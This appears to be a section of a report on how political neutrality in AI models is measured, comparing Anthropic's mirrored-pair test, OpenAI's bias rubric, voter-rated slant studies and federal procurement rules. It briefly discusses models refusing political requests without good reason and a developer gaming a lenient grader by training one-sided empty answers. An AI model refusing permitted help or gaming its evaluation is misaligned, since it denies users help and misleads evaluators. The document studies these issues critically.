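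Treating refusal to answer as neutral is reasonable for some political requests, but for others it would deny people useful help. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and found that about 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including research on policy and help with government services. Only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Refusing to recommend a candidate would therefore affect very few conversations, while refusing everything political would affect about one in 17.

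OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model in their tests, although OpenAI makes an exception for refusals that its own rules justify. The silence standard therefore conflicts with how these developers measure neutrality.

### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

Anthropic's test measures whether a model answers requests from opposing political sides equally well, not which position the model holds. The model gets two requests on the same topic, such as one about Democratic health care policy and one about Republican policy. It would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers.

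| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

An even-handed model can still give one-sided answers. Even Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in fewer than half of its responses. A model passes if it writes equally persuasive essays for and against a policy, but a user who asks for only one of them sees only one side. That is a reasonable way to handle a request for a persuasive essay. The score therefore measures fairness between users rather than the balance of each answer.

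Comparisons between companies are less reliable than comparisons among Claude models. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their developers' standing instructions, called system prompts, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such instructions can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with similar instructions.

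Claude might favour its own answers as the grader, but it didn't come first. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of them, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement between models could still reflect a shared blind spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A developer could exploit a grader like that by training a model to give polite, empty answers to one side.

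The score also has no direction. If 94% of the 1,350 pairs pass, 81 fail. Those failures could all favour the left, or half could favour each side. A signed score would separate these cases:

net slant = (pairs favouring the left − pairs favouring the right) / all pairs

The net slant would be 6% in the first case and zero in the second. Reports should give the ordinary score alongside the signed score, because a model that treated half of conservatives and half of liberals badly would also have a net slant of zero.

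Later Claude models have scored close to the maximum. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests to write funny political stories or persuade the user. Because there was no system prompt, the gain must come from the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

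By October the reported even-handedness score was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and a judge from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. That is too few pairs to check a score of 99%, because a result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%.

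A near-perfect score on this test doesn't rule out a political lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, yet it had a net liberal lean of about 15 points in the conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues replayed. The two results are compatible because most real questions don't come in mirrored pairs. A model can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still lean when it answers an open question.

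### Equal response to instructions

Researchers can also test for equal treatment by telling a model to answer as a left-wing person, then as a right-wing one, and comparing how well it complies. Bućan and colleagues show that the result depends on how the researcher measures compliance, unless the model starts in the centre.

Suppose a model normally scores 60 on a scale from 0 (fully right) to 100 (fully left). It scores 90 under the left-wing instruction and 20 under the right-wing one.

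| Instruction | Distance moved | Distance still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a left-winger | 30 | 10 |
| Answer as a right-winger | 40 | 20 |

The model moves farther under the right-wing instruction but ends closer to the requested extreme under the left-wing one, so which instruction it follows better depends on the measure. Bućan and colleagues argue that this explains some of the conflicting claims about which direction models are easier to steer. A study of whether a model follows both instructions equally well should therefore report where the model started, how far it moved, and how far it ended from the requested extreme.

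### A list of biased behaviours

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, counts five behaviours as bias: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias).

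The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed bias mostly in response to the angry questions. Angry liberal questions shifted them more than angry conservative ones, and an average score hides this unequal treatment.

The answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero either. This makes percentage improvements hard to interpret. If the example answers scored 0.05, a model that improved from 0.107 to 0.075 would cut its total score by 30%, but its distance from the examples by 56%.

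OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the share among political responses must be higher. If politics were as common in ChatGPT as in Anthropic's sample, the upper limit would be about 0.17% of political responses. That is still far below the 19% of old GPT replies that the judges in Aldahoul and colleagues' study labelled as liberal or conservative. However, the two studies used different models, graders and definitions. Aldahoul and colleagues count a one-sided essay as taking a side even if the user requested it, while OpenAI considers such an essay acceptable.

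In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, Edwards (2025) argues that the test measures something different from the objectivity OpenAI says it wants. None of the five behaviours is inaccuracy, which supports this criticism. A calm answer that covered both sides but got the facts wrong could score well.

Another risk is that a language model used to grade bias may itself be biased. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. If a grader made the same mistakes with chatbot answers, training a model until the grader rated it neutral would push the model to the right of neutral. Mirrored pairs offer some protection, because the grader compares two answers instead of judging one by its own standard of neutrality.

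### What users of both parties see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let users decide what counts as slanted. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. The participants compared answers in pairs and judged their slant, producing 180,126 ratings.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, users saw a left-leaning slant in almost every model's answer. Participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

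Because both parties saw a slant to the left, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. If only Republicans had seen it, the answers might have been neutral and those readers oversensitive. But the method has no clear rule for cases where the parties disagree. Suppose Republicans rate an answer as left-leaning by 0.4 and Democrats rate it as right-leaning by 0.4. The average is zero, so the answer counts as neutral even though neither party rated it neutral.

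A short instruction to be neutral made the models' answers more ambivalent and reduced the slant people perceived in them, especially among Republicans. This is good evidence that developers can change how political answers come across, but not that the new answers were more accurate or covered the arguments better. A model could add "people disagree about this" to every answer and still leave out one side's best point.

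Gemini did well both with these users and on Anthropic's test, while OpenAI's models did relatively badly on both. But in the replayed conversations, the old GPT replies had the smallest liberal lean. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different model versions, but anyone claiming that one company's models are more neutral than another's should specify the versions and the definition of "neutral".

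### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government's definition of neutrality covers developers' conduct as well as models' outputs. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means in part that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

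The White House guidance of December 2025 told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. It relies mainly on disclosure, such as documents describing the model and its acceptable uses, and on a channel for users to report outputs that break the principles. It doesn't set a maximum slant or name a reference group. Hall objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration demanded AI free of ideological bias without explaining how to define or measure that bias, or how to avoid government censorship.

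Scaling can't fill this gap by itself, because an ideal point shows where a model's answers fall but not why. The three models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared before and after post-training all moved left, but the models' answers don't show that anyone intended the shift. A vendor could honestly say that it built in no partisan judgements and still sell a model that leans politically. The rule is less clear about a vendor that measures a lean and leaves it in place.

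A contract that requires a model to be measurably neutral would have to name the test, the prompts and the reference point. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments might require it to treat comments from each side equally. The median voter would be a strange reference point for that task, since the agency wants the summary to reflect the comments, whatever the electorate thinks.

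### Questions with a factual answer

Any definition of neutrality based on a midpoint can favor a wrong answer when one side is closer to the truth. Suppose one party's voters think unemployment rose by two points last year, the other's think it fell by two, and it actually fell by one. The midpoint answer is that nothing changed, which is wrong. The accurate answer looks slanted because it is closer to one party's view.

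Existing tests already have this problem. The PCT's statement about astrology, for example, counts toward a model's political coordinates. Equal treatment has a similar weakness. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers give equally strong evidence, and some of the requests it grades are for research that supports a position. If the research mostly favours one side, a model can match the two answers only by overstating the evidence for the other side or leaving out some of the evidence for the favoured one.

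One reply is to demand neutrality only on questions of value. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall defend their study in a related way. They doubt that people mistook facts for political slant, because most of the questions involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle, and because members of both parties saw a slant.

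This reply works well for clear cases, but many policy questions mix facts and values. A debate over raising the minimum wage involves both the factual question of whether the raise would reduce employment and the value judgment of how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. A test can separate them by checking a model's claims about employment against the research and checking whether it explains the case for each trade-off equally well. Someone still has to decide which claims the research has settled, and the parties may disagree about that too.

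Respondents support or oppose each survey item on the CES scale, so no item has a factually correct answer, but facts can still affect how people respond. If voters would change their minds after learning more about a policy, a well-informed model might differ from the median voter for reasons unrelated to partisanship. To test this, researchers could give a sample of voters the same information as the model and use their median as a second reference point.

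### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because choices about training data, algorithms and interaction with users all introduce slant. They add that full neutrality wouldn't always be desirable. But they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a developer can still make a system more neutral.

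They propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting several reasonable views or telling the user that the answer is slanted. Others apply to a whole system or to the market, where people could choose among models with different slants. These techniques can conflict. A market of openly partisan models might be balanced overall even if every model in it failed the median-voter test. That balance would help only people who used more than one model.

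The measurements support the claim that no model can satisfy every definition. A model can't be at both 0.30 and 0.50 on the CES scale, or refuse political requests and also help both sides with them. Adding requirements makes even a single definition harder to meet, as Anthropic points out about its own test. A pair of answers with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

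One objection is that a developer can't approximate neutrality without knowing where the centre is, because people who disagree about the centre will also disagree about whether a model is getting closer to it. This is true when the model is between the rival centres. For example, moving from 0.35 to 0.45 takes it away from the median voter and toward the midpoint between the parties.

For many models, though, the choice of centre doesn't change which side of it they are on. The three reference points on the CES scale were 0.30, about 0.42 and 0.50. GPT-4o, with an average of −0.22, is to the left of all three, and a move to 0.10 would bring it closer to each. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, at 0.34, is to the right of the first and to the left of the other two, so people who disagree about its slant may be disagreeing about where the centre is, not about the model.
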